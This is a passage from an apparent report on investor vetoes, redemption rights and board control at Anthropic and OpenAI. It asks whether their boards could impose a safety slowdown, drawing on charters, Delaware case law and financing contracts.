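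Large investors usually also have a right of first offer, which lets them buy part of any new issue before outsiders do. Under the 2025 model agreement, they have 20 days to decide, and those who take their full share have 10 more days to claim what others left. This right can delay a rescue financing by about a month but cannot stop it, since the company may sell the rest to outsiders on terms no better for them than those it offered the investors. NVCA says companies and investors often negotiate the allocation and waive the formal right, but having it strengthens the investors' position.

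An investor's threat to block a rescue is not always credible, because the investor may lose its own money by doing so. The threat becomes credible if the investor would do better from an immediate sale. Suppose the investor paid $5 billion for its 2 percent stake and has a liquidation preference for that amount. A rival offers $50 billion for the company today. If the company finishes its safety work instead, it will be worth either $300 billion or nothing, with equal probability. These figures ignore the new investor's share.

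| | Sale today | Average result of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Investor with 2% | $5bn | ½ × $6bn = $3bn |
| Everyone else | $45bn | ½ × $294bn = $147bn |

The investor prefers the sale, although waiting is worth three times as much to the owners as a group. The other owners would gain by paying the investor a little over $2 billion to consent to waiting, but the investor could demand much more.

A "pay-to-play" clause can weaken this threat. Under the optional version in the model charter, if investors do not put enough money into a new round, some or all of their preferred stock converts into common stock and they lose the vetoes attached to the converted shares. A company cannot easily add such a clause during a crisis, because the investors it would affect may have to approve it.

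### Self-dealing and evidence on bargaining

Vetoes can protect investors when founders control the company. Suppose the founders hold 80 percent of the votes and choose the board. They could sell the company, worth 100, for 50 to another company they own. An investor with a 20 percent stake and no special rights would receive 10 instead of 20. It could sue the directors, but a veto would let it stop the sale before it lost money. Some charters limit such deals directly. One in CapEdge restricts deals with directors, senior managers and their families unless the deal is worth less than $1 million or meets other safeguards, such as fair terms and approval by the Series C director.

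The same protection could be justified at an AI company. A founder might give valuable models to another company they control and call it cooperation on safety. An investor with a veto could demand an explanation. But the veto would also apply to a sincere attempt to help a safer developer, and the investor could refuse for purely financial reasons.

The best evidence on how blocking rights affect bargaining concerns common shareholders. Broughman and Fried (2010), in *Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms*, studied 50 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 and 2004. In 11 of the sales, common shareholders received money even though the venture capitalists had not received their full liquidation preferences. The venture capitalists gave up an average of $3.7 million, or about 11 percent of what they were owed. They were more likely to do so when common shareholders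 had more power to impede the sale, for instance through the separate vote that California law can give them.

Shareholders who can obstruct a deal can therefore get paid to let it proceed, and preferred shareholders with a veto should be able to do the same. But the payments were modest, and the companies were far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. The study also covers only completed sales, so it cannot show how often a veto prevented one.

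In a follow-up, *Do VCs Use Inside Rounds to Dilute Founders?* (2012), Broughman and Fried looked for a more aggressive tactic, in which existing investors keep outsiders away and then fund the company themselves at an unfairly low price. They found little evidence of it. Existing investors usually funded a round themselves when the company could not attract new money, and they paid relatively high prices compared with rounds led by outsiders. That is mildly reassuring for a board that expects to need a rescue, although these investors were venture funds, not suppliers with orders from the company to protect.

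In the ION case, the Court of Chancery gave a rare estimate of what an investor's consent was worth. After declining to cancel the notes, it decided in 2013 that the company would have paid $300,000 for that consent if it had asked. The figure was no higher because the company had other ways to raise the money. A frontier developer with six months of cash and no other lender would have had to offer far more.

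## Who can block decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

The standard veto lists are only a rough guide to Anthropic and OpenAI, because other parties hold much of the power that investors usually bargain for. At Anthropic, those parties are a trust and the co-founders. At OpenAI, a nonprofit chooses the board under terms it agreed with California's attorney general. Investors have still had some power to obstruct decisions, and Anthropic's charter once contained a rule that could have helped them resist a board majority.

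### Anthropic's 61 percent rule

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The Trust has room for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the number of those directors would rise gradually. Anthropic expected them to become a majority within four years. It also created a board seat for its Series C and later investors to fill, so that investors would still be represented as the Trust's power grew.

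Sometime between September 2023 and March 2025, Anthropic added a charter clause that gave the investors' director more power. Under the clause, the board might need either that director's approval or the votes of at least 61 percent of the directors then serving to act on "any of the matters set forth in the Investors' Rights Agreement". The board had five seats at the time and now has seven.

| Directors serving | Chosen by the Trust | Trust's share of votes | Enough for 61%? | Votes needed |
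|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 60% | No | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 66.7% | Yes | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 57.1% | No | 5 |

On a full board of five or seven, the Trust's directors would have had a majority but not the required 61%. The drafters may have had the five-seat board in mind, since three of five directors is 60%, and 61 is the next whole percentage. With one of the seven seats empty, the Trust's four directors would have been enough, but only if the empty seat was not one of the Trust's.

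The rule did not give the investors' director a veto, because the other directors could outvote that person. Suppose the Trust had chosen four of seven directors, those four wanted to replace the chief executive, and the list covered that decision. They would have needed one more vote from Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; or Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders elected. Investors could therefore use the rule to block the Trust's directors only if both founders on the board sided with them.

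If the founders had supported a slowdown, the plan would have had six of seven votes, and Razavi's refusal would have made no difference. If they had opposed it, they and Razavi could have stopped any part of the plan on the list, even against a majority.

Anthropic kept that list private until October 26, 2026, when, Rijo reports, it filed the investors' rights agreement among Exhibits 4.1 to 4.7 of its registration statement. The filed agreement may differ from the one in force in 2025. If the 2025 list resembled the National Venture Capital Association's model, it covered dismissing top executives and material budget changes, but not releases or training runs. In that case, three of the five directors could have voted to halt training, but they would have needed a fourth vote to dismiss a chief executive who ignored them or to move the training run's budget into safety research.

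### What the September 2026 charter changed

Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 to prepare for its listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the new version omits the 61 percent clause. Common shareholders elected two of the seven directors, the two Amodeis. Preferred shareholders elected Razavi, and the Trust elected the other four.

The charter left the investors' director with one special power, which covered certain issues of new stock, such as a new option plan for employees. If the director did not approve an issue, anti-dilution terms would apply. These usually let preferred shares convert into more common stock, which compensates investors at the expense of everyone else. Withholding approval could make it more expensive to keep staff during a slowdown, but could not prevent the slowdown.

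loops suspected that the investors' rights agreement still gave the director other powers. This is possible, because Delaware law now allows such vetoes in private contracts. Unless the agreement did so, the Trust's four directors could now carry any ordinary board vote by themselves, including those on the old list.

Jay Kreps, a director the Trust had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three Trust directors on a board of six, one short of a majority. Under the charter, the chief executive casts an extra vote to break a tie, unless he has a conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had voted for a slowdown and the other three against, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided the matter. The trustees could fix this by filling the seat, as loops urged them to do.

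The Trust has little direct power beyond choosing directors. Anthropic must tell it in advance about some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The trustees cannot veto these actions. They can only use the notice to find out what their directors intend to do, and replace them if necessary. Anthropic did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily business, but suggested it could, for example, ensure that leaders have reasons to evaluate models for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market.

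### How shareholders can overrule the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained board seats.

The March 2025 charter set two alternative thresholds. The first was approval by holders of 85 percent of the voting stock, so anyone with more than 15 percent of the votes could prevent it from being met. The second was approval by holders of all of the following: 75 percent of the founders' shares, half of the Series A preferred stock, and 75 percent of the remaining voting preferred stock. Investors could not meet the second threshold without most of the founders' shares.

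Google and Amazon, the largest outside shareholders, had no part in either calculation because their stock carries no vote. This reduced both the number of shares needed to overrule the Trust and the number needed to prevent that. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, and 280 of them are non-voting, roughly the proportion of Anthropic that Google and Amazon now own. Overruling the Trust takes 85 percent of the other 720, or 612 shares, instead of the 850 it would take if every share had a vote. A group needs 109 shares to prevent it, instead of 151.

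An earlier version of the charter also required three-quarters of the board to approve any charter amendment that altered the Trust's powers. On a board of seven, that means six votes, so the Trust's own directors could have blocked the amendment. The requirement did not protect the Trust from changes to the separate trust agreement.

In October 2026, loops found no way in the amended charter to overrule the Trust without its consent and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic published its trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. After reading the registration statement, Mowshowitz reported that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

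Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a new class of stock, Class E, which gives employees other than the co-founders a vote only on "certain limited matters" and has no economic value. Rijo found in the exhibits that employees lose these shares if they go to work for a competitor.

This arrangement excludes outside investors from a decision to overrule the Trust, but employees' financial interests could still influence it. Many employees also own ordinary Anthropic stock, and a long slowdown could cost them much of their savings. Investors who wanted to overrule the Trust would have to persuade employees and founders, some of whom might already agree with them.

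Some legal scholars think a body like the Trust needs an exit of this kind. Fortune (2026) describes a paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that the guardians of a company's mission harm investors and also defeat the mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social aims. Anthropic's trustees also elect their successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

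A failsafe reduces the damage that bad trustees can do, but founders and employees can use it just as easily against good trustees who make an expensive decision. No wording in a trust agreement can reliably separate the two cases.

### What the listing did to investors' votes

Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026 replaced this system. The November 2 amendment to the registration statement kept the five share classes of the October filing, none of which is preferred stock. Preferred shareholders therefore lost their first claim on sale proceeds, their separate class vote, and their own director. The contracts may preserve some other rights. Under the National Venture Capital Association's model agreement, investors keep the right to have their shares registered for sale after the company goes public, but the company's promises about board approvals end.

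| Class | Holder | Vote | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| A | The public, founders, staff and earlier investors | Together, the remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
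| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

When Anthropic listed its shares, investors lost the board seat that Razavi had held on their behalf. The founders' share now determines who fills it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a warning in the filing that public shareholders' votes will rarely change the result of a shareholder decision or board election.

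The founders need very little stock to keep this control. The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent. They would then own about 2 percent of the company but still cast 50.1 percent of the votes, because new shares cannot dilute Class F. Rijo describes two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities, so donated shares may not give outsiders more influence.

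Investors seem to have accepted this willingly. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the founders' new share. Preferred shareholders usually vote separately on charter changes that harm them, so they probably could have refused, but refusing might have delayed a very profitable listing.

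New buyers did not object much to having almost no influence either. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the IPO raised $81.3 billion, apparently excluding the extra shares the underwriters could buy. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) shows how strong demand for the stock was. A frontier AI company can evidently raise a lot of money without giving investors a veto, at least when its business is growing quickly.

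Public shareholders could gain influence if the founders disagree. If a majority of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its vote follows the split among the public's Class A votes. If 60 percent of those votes went to a candidate who opposed a slowdown, that candidate would win. The share also disappears if fewer than three co-founders remain at the company for 90 days.

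The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. If each group included one of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose, shareholders would need three annual elections to replace all three. They would still have replaced only a minority of the board, because the Trust's right to choose the majority does not expire.

Google and Amazon hold non-voting stock, so they have less voting power than a member of the public who owns one Class A share. Delaware law gives holders of non-voting stock a vote mainly on charter amendments that would specifically harm their class, not on mergers, budgets or model releases. Both companies would have to rely on their cloud and funding contracts to resist a slowdown.

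The Trust's four directors could therefore impose a slowdown over the founders' objections if the trustees filled the empty seat and all four agreed. It is less clear who would normally make the decision. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that decisions about dangerous models must go to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both chosen by the Trust. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its trustees in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

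### OpenAI's nonprofit and its list of approvals

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, has more formal power over its company than Anthropic's Trust does. Its Class N stock in the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, gives it the sole power to appoint every director. Anthropic also has stock called Class N, but that stock has no vote. The main public source for the Foundation's powers is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on October 27 so that the state would not oppose its restructuring.

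As long as the nonprofit holds Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of the charter that states its mission
- agree to a merger or sale of the company, or sell material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some issues of Class B common stock
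- change the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock

These rights resemble the protective provisions that preferred shareholders usually hold, but here they protect a charity's control. They also largely prevent the nonprofit from losing that control through dilution by new investors. Its 26 percent stake can shrink with every funding round, but its power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of that stake, and only the nonprofit can decide to give up the Class N shares.

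The list leaves out borrowing and new preferred stock that carries no vote on directors. OpenAI Group could therefore give an investor vetoes over later funding without the nonprofit's formal approval, as long as the vetoes did not single out Class N stock for harm. The nonprofit could replace the directors who made such a deal, but the company would still have to honour it.

OpenAI's nonprofit must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that weakens Class N stock, or a move out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review material transactions at the nonprofit's expense. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but not an automatic veto. The requirement does not apply to an ordinary safety delay, so the board could postpone a release without waiting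 for the state.

The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the "OpenAI Charter", a 2018 statement of principles that is separate from the company's certificate of incorporation. The California Attorney General describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. In it, OpenAI promises to assist a safety-conscious rival that is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI). A board that slowed the company's own work to keep that promise could cite the memorandum for support. If keeping the promise required selling material assets, the board would need the nonprofit's approval, and a sale of the whole company would also require notice to the state.

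### A committee that can halt releases

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee must also have an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the nonprofit and OpenAI Group.

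The committee's power over other kinds of slowdown is less certain. It oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models, so it could probably refuse to approve a training run that lacked adequate safeguards. But the memorandum mentions halting a release as the strongest measure and does not mention halting training. It also does not give the committee control of the budget. If the company's directors refused to stop a training run, the nonprofit's surest remedy would be to replace them.

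Investors cannot outvote the committee, and their losses are not supposed to affect its decisions. OpenAI Group's charter must require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, where they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The law usually requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. Anthropic's registration statement describes only this balancing duty.

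Suppose OpenAI's directors can either release a model now and earn $5 billion, or test it for six more months and lose those sales. The mission-only rule requires them to ignore the $5 billion loss to shareholders, which they would have to weigh under the balancing duty.

Directors could still consider the money without mentioning shareholders. A director who agreed with Altman that the mission needs hundreds of billions of dollars could vote against the delay because it would leave OpenAI with $5 billion less to spend on that mission. Directors could also disagree about whether a decision concerns safety. Withholding a model that might help someone build a weapon clearly does, but investors could describe a general cut in development spending as a business decision.

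The rule's effect depends on who applies it as well as on its wording. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she pointed out that many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

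The California Attorney General obtained some protection against overlap between the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, may sit only on the nonprofit's board, though he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, at least one other current director of the nonprofit also had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties. In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and became a non-voting observer at the company's. He is an AI safety researcher and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust.

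OpenAI can delay a model without the committee acting first. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee matters most when Altman wants to release a model that its members don't want released.

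The attorney general can ask a court in San Francisco to enforce the agreement, and OpenAI cannot end it alone. The nonprofit must also give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. An investor who made funding conditional on weakening that committee would therefore risk involving the state in the negotiation.

### What Microsoft gave up and obtained

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI gave it more influence over the company's restructuring than any other investor had. OpenAI wanted to replace Microsoft's claim on future profits with shares, and a company generally cannot change an investor's contractual claim without that investor's agreement. Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, only an observer seat that it gave up in July 2024. The two companies announced their new terms on October 28, 2025, the day the restructuring closed.

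| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial claim | A share of profits up to a cap | About 27% of OpenAI Group, worth roughly $135bn |
| Rights to use OpenAI's models and products | Only technology from before AGI | Until 2032, including models developed after AGI |
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | An independent panel must confirm OpenAI's declaration |
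| Cloud computing | First refusal on new capacity | No first refusal, but OpenAI will buy another $250bn of services |

Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The announcement did not mention any right for Microsoft to veto releases, training runs or research budgets. Microsoft had already obtained through negotiation most of what a veto might have won it: stock without a profit cap, a huge cloud order, and years of access to OpenAI's technology.

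The October 2025 change to the AGI terms took a power away from OpenAI's nonprofit. Until then, its board could have declared that OpenAI had reached AGI and kept the resulting technology out of Microsoft's licence. A board worried about misuse might have valued that option, and Microsoft had good reason to want it removed.

The licence also limits what a slowdown at OpenAI could achieve. If OpenAI stopped training, Microsoft could keep using the models it had already licensed, subject to safety guardrails that the announcement did not describe. Microsoft might also have access to a new model that OpenAI withheld from the public, because under the October terms its research rights covered models meant only for internal use. Those rights were to last until the panel confirmed AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

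Until April 2026, Microsoft could use its exclusive right to resell OpenAI's products to obstruct Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI, although its shares gave it no power to do so.

### What other investors could still block at OpenAI

The nonprofit may not be the only party that can remove OpenAI Group's directors. The California Attorney General calls the nonprofit's power to appoint them "sole" but does not use that word for its power to remove them. The approval list also restricts shares that vote for directors but exempts Class B common stock. Under Delaware's usual rule, shareholders who elect directors can also remove them, so Class B holders may have a part in removals.

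If so, investors might be able to dismiss directors who had ordered a slowdown. The nonprofit would still choose the replacements and could appoint people with the same views. The power would therefore be more useful for punishing directors than for changing policy, but a director who expected to be removed might be more reluctant to vote for a halt. OpenAI Group's charter, which anyone can order from Delaware, would show who holds this power.

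The charter would also set out the rights of Series C stock, including any separate vote for investors such as Amazon. Contracts such as Amazon's purchase agreement and Investment Letter could add other rights.

Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins, but a federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, after former directors testified that Altman had misled them, Fortune reported. The lawsuit left OpenAI's structure in place, so the nonprofit can still choose a board that would stop training for a year. But if the Series C holders can veto stock that ranks above theirs, that board might need their consent to raise enough money to last the year.

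## Rights to demand money back

A redemption right lets an investor make the company buy back the investor's shares at a set price. A board relying on the company's reserves during a slowdown would have reason to fear both this right and an investor's veto over new stock, which can stop the company from raising money by selling shares. But Delaware law makes redemption rights much harder to enforce than they look, and a lender who wants repayment is in a far stronger position than a shareholder.

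### How a redemption works

A redemption right normally appears in the charter. The National Venture Capital Association's model charter has an optional version, which works like this:

1. An agreed date passes, often the fifth anniversary of the investment.
2. Holders of an agreed share of the preferred stock, usually a majority, send the company a written request.
3. The company owes them what they paid plus any unpaid dividends. Some investors negotiate for the shares' market value if that is higher.
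4. The company pays in three annual instalments.
5. If the law prevents it from paying in full, the company buys as many shares as it lawfully can, in proportion to each holder's stake. It buys the rest as soon as the law allows.

Suppose investors paid $6 billion for stock with a dividend of 5 percent a year, which the company never paid out. After five years they could demand $7.5 billion, paid in three annual installments of $2.5 billion. They would do so only if their shares were worth less than $7.5 billion. A slowdown could lower the value of the shares enough to make investors want their money back, though it would not bring the date forward. It could also delay a stock listing, which usually ends the right to demand repayment.

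Investors have a reasonable case for the right to demand their money back. A venture fund usually has to repay its own backers after about ten years, and without this right, founders who never sell or list the company could keep the fund's money indefinitely.

American venture investors have largely stopped asking for redemption rights. Most of the contracts that Kaplan and Strömberg collected from the late 1980s and 1990s included one, but only a few percent of the deals in law firms' surveys from the 2020s did. OpenAI's investors nevertheless obtained a kind of refund right in 2024.

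### What Delaware law lets a company pay

Section 160 of Delaware's corporation statute forbids a company to buy back its own shares if its capital is impaired or the purchase would impair it. In practice, this usually limits spending on buybacks to the company's surplus, which is its assets minus its debts and the par value of its shares (a nominal sum, often tiny). The statute makes an exception for preferred stock that the company retires while formally reducing its capital. The rule protects creditors, who lend on the assumption that shareholders will not take the company's assets first.

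Courts have also long barred a company from redeeming shares if it is insolvent or if the payment would make it insolvent. A company that cannot pay its bills on time is insolvent even if its assets are worth more than its debts.

The second limit matters more for an AI company. Suppose a developer has $3 billion in cash, $97 billion in chips, models and other assets, and $40 billion in debts. Its surplus is close to $60 billion, so section 160 would allow a redemption of $10 billion. But if it needs $2.5 billion of its cash for bills due in the next few months and cannot borrow more, it can safely pay only $500 million.

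### The ThoughtWorks case

The leading decision on these limits is *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc* (Laster, 2010). In April 2000, a group of investment funds, SVIP, bought most of the preferred stock of ThoughtWorks, a Chicago software consultancy, for $26.6 million. ThoughtWorks expected to go public within a year or two, but the two sides also negotiated redemption terms in case it did not. ThoughtWorks proposed redemption after seven years, in twelve quarterly instalments, while SVIP asked for four years. They agreed on five years with no instalments, and the company promised to redeem the stock "for cash out of any funds legally available therefor".

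The technology bubble had just begun to burst, and ThoughtWorks never held the offering. The stock earned a 9 percent annual dividend, compounded twice a year, so the redemption price kept growing and reached about $43 million by 2005. ThoughtWorks approached 45 lenders, and none would lend more than $20 million. It offered $12.8 million for all the preferred stock, and SVIP refused.

From 2006, the board met every quarter with lawyers and financial advisers to work out how much it could pay. It made eight redemptions worth $4.1 million in total. By April 2010 the redemption price was $66.9 million. SVIP argued that "funds legally available" meant surplus, and its expert valued the surplus at $68 million to $137 million, enough to pay the redemption price in full.

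Laster ruled for the company. Surplus is an accounting figure, and a company cannot pay anyone with it. He quoted a legal treatise: "No one ever received a package of surplus for Christmas." Each word in the clause set its own requirement:

- "Funds" meant cash or something the company could readily turn into cash.
- "Available" meant on hand, or easy to obtain by selling assets or borrowing.
- "Legally" meant that the payment would not break section 160 or any other rule, including the ban on redemptions that cause insolvency.

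He also refused to replace the board's estimate with his own. An investor who disputes a careful board's figure must show that the directors acted in bad faith, used unreliable methods or data, or reached a figure so far off that it amounted to fraud.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in 2011 without deciding whether "funds legally available" means surplus. *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc*, a summary by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, explains that the court did not need to decide this because SVIP had failed to prove its case even under that definition. An investor could therefore argue again that the phrase means surplus, but would still face the older rule against redemptions that make a company insolvent.

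The case shows that a redemption right may be worth little when the company is short of cash, and that a right the company cannot satisfy still causes trouble. In 2003, two years before any payment was due, ThoughtWorks' founder named the redemption as one of the company's top three priorities. The charter made the duty to redeem continuous, so the board had to look for spare cash every quarter. In 2010 the company found a lender willing to provide $25 million, less expenses, if all the preferred shareholders gave up their stock, but SVIP refused that too.

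### When directors try too hard to pay

In *Hsu v. ODN Holding* (2017), the same judge considered a board that had done the opposite. ODN, an internet company formerly called Oversee.net, had sold $150 million of preferred stock in 2008 to the private equity firm Oak Hill, which could demand redemption after five years. Oak Hill later gained control of the company. According to the complaint, the board then stopped pursuing growth, sold most of the company's businesses and saved the cash. It used more than $80 million to redeem Oak Hill's shares and offered executives bonuses linked to the redemptions. Frederick Hsu, a co-founder who held common stock, sued.

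Laster let most of the case go ahead. Directors must try to increase the company's long-term value for its shareholders as owners of what remains after contractual claims are paid, and preferred shareholders' special rights are contractual claims. ODN had to respect Oak Hill's right, but the board did not have to dismantle the business in advance to pay as much as possible. It could have kept investing and redeemed the stock later, once the company had grown.

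At that stage, the court had to assume Hsu's account was true. After a trial, Laster ruled for the defendants in 2020. He found that the common stock would probably have been worth nothing under the alternative plans too, so its holders had lost nothing of value.

Together, the two cases give a cautious AI board some protection. A redemption demand does not require the board to sell research teams or computing equipment at any price, and directors who did so to please a controlling investor could be sued. However, the duty in the ODN case was to protect shareholders' long-term value. A board that refused to redeem stock because it wanted to spend the money on safety work with no commercial return would need a different argument.

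### OpenAI's two-year refund clause

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. Investors could ask for their money back if the company did not finish changing to a for-profit structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). The contracts are unpublished, and press accounts of the right differ:

- Axios described a right to a refund and did not limit it to particular investors.
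- ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* attributed the right to only some of the investors, who could either renegotiate or take back their funds if OpenAI had not made specific changes.
- The Peak's *OpenAI closes record funding round* relayed a New York Times report, based on documents, that the investment would turn into debt.

These could be partial descriptions of one clause, since an investor whose stake becomes a loan can usually demand repayment. But the difference matters legally. OpenAI's for-profit arm was then a limited liability company, so section 160 did not apply to it. Delaware's statute for such companies instead forbids payments to owners that would leave the company owing more than the fair value of its assets. If the investment had become debt, the investors would have been creditors, and neither limit would have protected OpenAI.

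Some press reports put the interest at 9 percent a year. At that rate, compounded annually, OpenAI would have owed about $7.8 billion after two years. That was a large sum for the company when it agreed to the clause. CSET's *OpenAI Raises $6.6 Billion, but Departures Point to Difficult Transition* (2024) cites a forecast that OpenAI would lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion.

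The clause also added to the pressure of SoftBank's 2025 condition, because failing to restructure could have cost OpenAI money twice. Missing SoftBank's deadline would have left the company with roughly $21.5 billion at the end of 2025. If it had then spent $1 billion a month more than it earned and raised nothing else, it would have had about $12.5 billion at the start of October 2026. A refund of $7.8 billion would have reduced that to $4.7 billion, enough for less than five months at that rate.

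OpenAI restructured about eleven months before the deadline, and no investor is publicly known to have asked for a refund. An investor might have argued that OpenAI had not made every promised change, since the nonprofit kept control, but the strength of that argument depends on the list of changes, which is unpublished. Investors had no reason to make the argument by then, because OpenAI's valuation had risen to about $500 billion and their shares were worth much more than a refund with 9 percent interest.

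As with SoftBank's condition, a halt to training would not have triggered the right if OpenAI still restructured in time. A refusal to restructure was the board decision most likely to trigger it.

### Why a lender has a stronger claim

As a way around the ThoughtWorks decision, an article on Mondaq (2011), a site that republishes law firms' work, suggested convertible debt or debt with a right to buy shares for investors worried that a company might be unable to redeem its stock. It advised those who still chose redeemable stock to insist on penalties if the company did not redeem it in full.

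A convertible note has a maturity date, on which the company must repay whatever the lender has not turned into shares. It also lists events of default, such as a missed payment or a broken promise, after which the lender can usually demand immediate repayment of the whole amount.

| | Redeemable preferred stock | Convertible note |
|---|---|---|
| When payment falls due | After an agreed date, if the holders ask | At maturity, or earlier after a default |
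| Legal limit on payment | The company needs surplus and must stay solvent | No similar limit on repaying a valid debt |
| If the company lacks cash | The board decides how much it can safely pay | A court can order payment of the full debt |
| Rank in bankruptcy | Behind all creditors | Ahead of all shareholders |

A shareholder does not become a creditor merely because the redemption date has passed. Laster cited a 1929 federal case in which a preferred shareholder argued the opposite and lost.

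A lender with a court order may still have to accept less than the full amount if the company does not have the cash. But the lender can threaten to seize assets or push the company into bankruptcy, which SVIP could not do. A default is also more dangerous for a company than a missed redemption, because other lenders' contracts may treat a default on one debt as a default on theirs.

Convertible notes pose less risk to a company once they become stock, because their holders can no longer demand repayment. Anthropic's earlier convertible notes became shares at its listing, so a slowdown can now reduce the value of the holders' investment without requiring Anthropic to repay it.

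### Broadcom's notes and the lease behind them

Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent, and these notes are also convertible. The agreement, Exhibit 4.4 to Anthropic's registration statement, took effect on March 31, 2026. Rijo explains that the notes cover only the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes under a separate equipment lease. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report, puts that five-year lease at $125.2 billion, so the notes could cover about a third of it.

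Anthropic can postpone rent by issuing the notes, but it did not expect to issue any before its listing. It has no loan to repay under them until it issues one.

Interest on a note is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic used a $1 billion note to pay rent and left it outstanding for five years, the debt would grow to about $1.56 billion at the normal rate of 9 percent. At 13 percent, the rate for notes issued during a "Breach Period", it would grow to about $1.90 billion, or $340 million more.

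The normal rate of 9 percent seems close to what other lenders charge. Semafor reported that on a separate set of loans, for chips that Anthropic will use, lenders wanted 4.75 to 5 percent on the part that Broadcom guaranteed and 8.75 to 9 percent on the part that relied on Anthropic's own credit. The comparison is rough because Broadcom's notes can also convert into shares, which normally lowers the interest rate. But it suggests that 9 percent is an ordinary rate for lending to Anthropic and that the extra 4 points are a penalty.

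A board considering a slowdown therefore needs to know what starts a Breach Period. Rijo gives the two rates but not the events that determine which one applies. The name suggests that the period starts when Anthropic breaks a promise, probably in the notes or the lease, and that falling sales or a lack of new models would not be enough on their own. Anthropic's prospectus supports this reading. According to KSL, it warns that certain "payment or performance defaults" could make much of the company's lease bill due immediately and restrict its use of the notes to pay that bill.

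If that is right, a delayed release would not start a Breach Period. A halt to training would not start one either, provided Anthropic kept paying rent and accepting equipment. A cut in development spending is riskier, because if the board refused delivery of chips or stopped paying for them, Broadcom could treat this as a default. Handing leased computing capacity to a safer developer might also break the lease, since equipment leases often restrict who may use the equipment.

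Having to pay the rent early would be a much larger problem than the higher interest rate. If the entire $125.2 billion became due, Anthropic could pay it, but doing so would use about half of its roughly $249 billion in reserves and leave far less for a long pause. Anthropic has also placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more, which would tie up part of its reserves.

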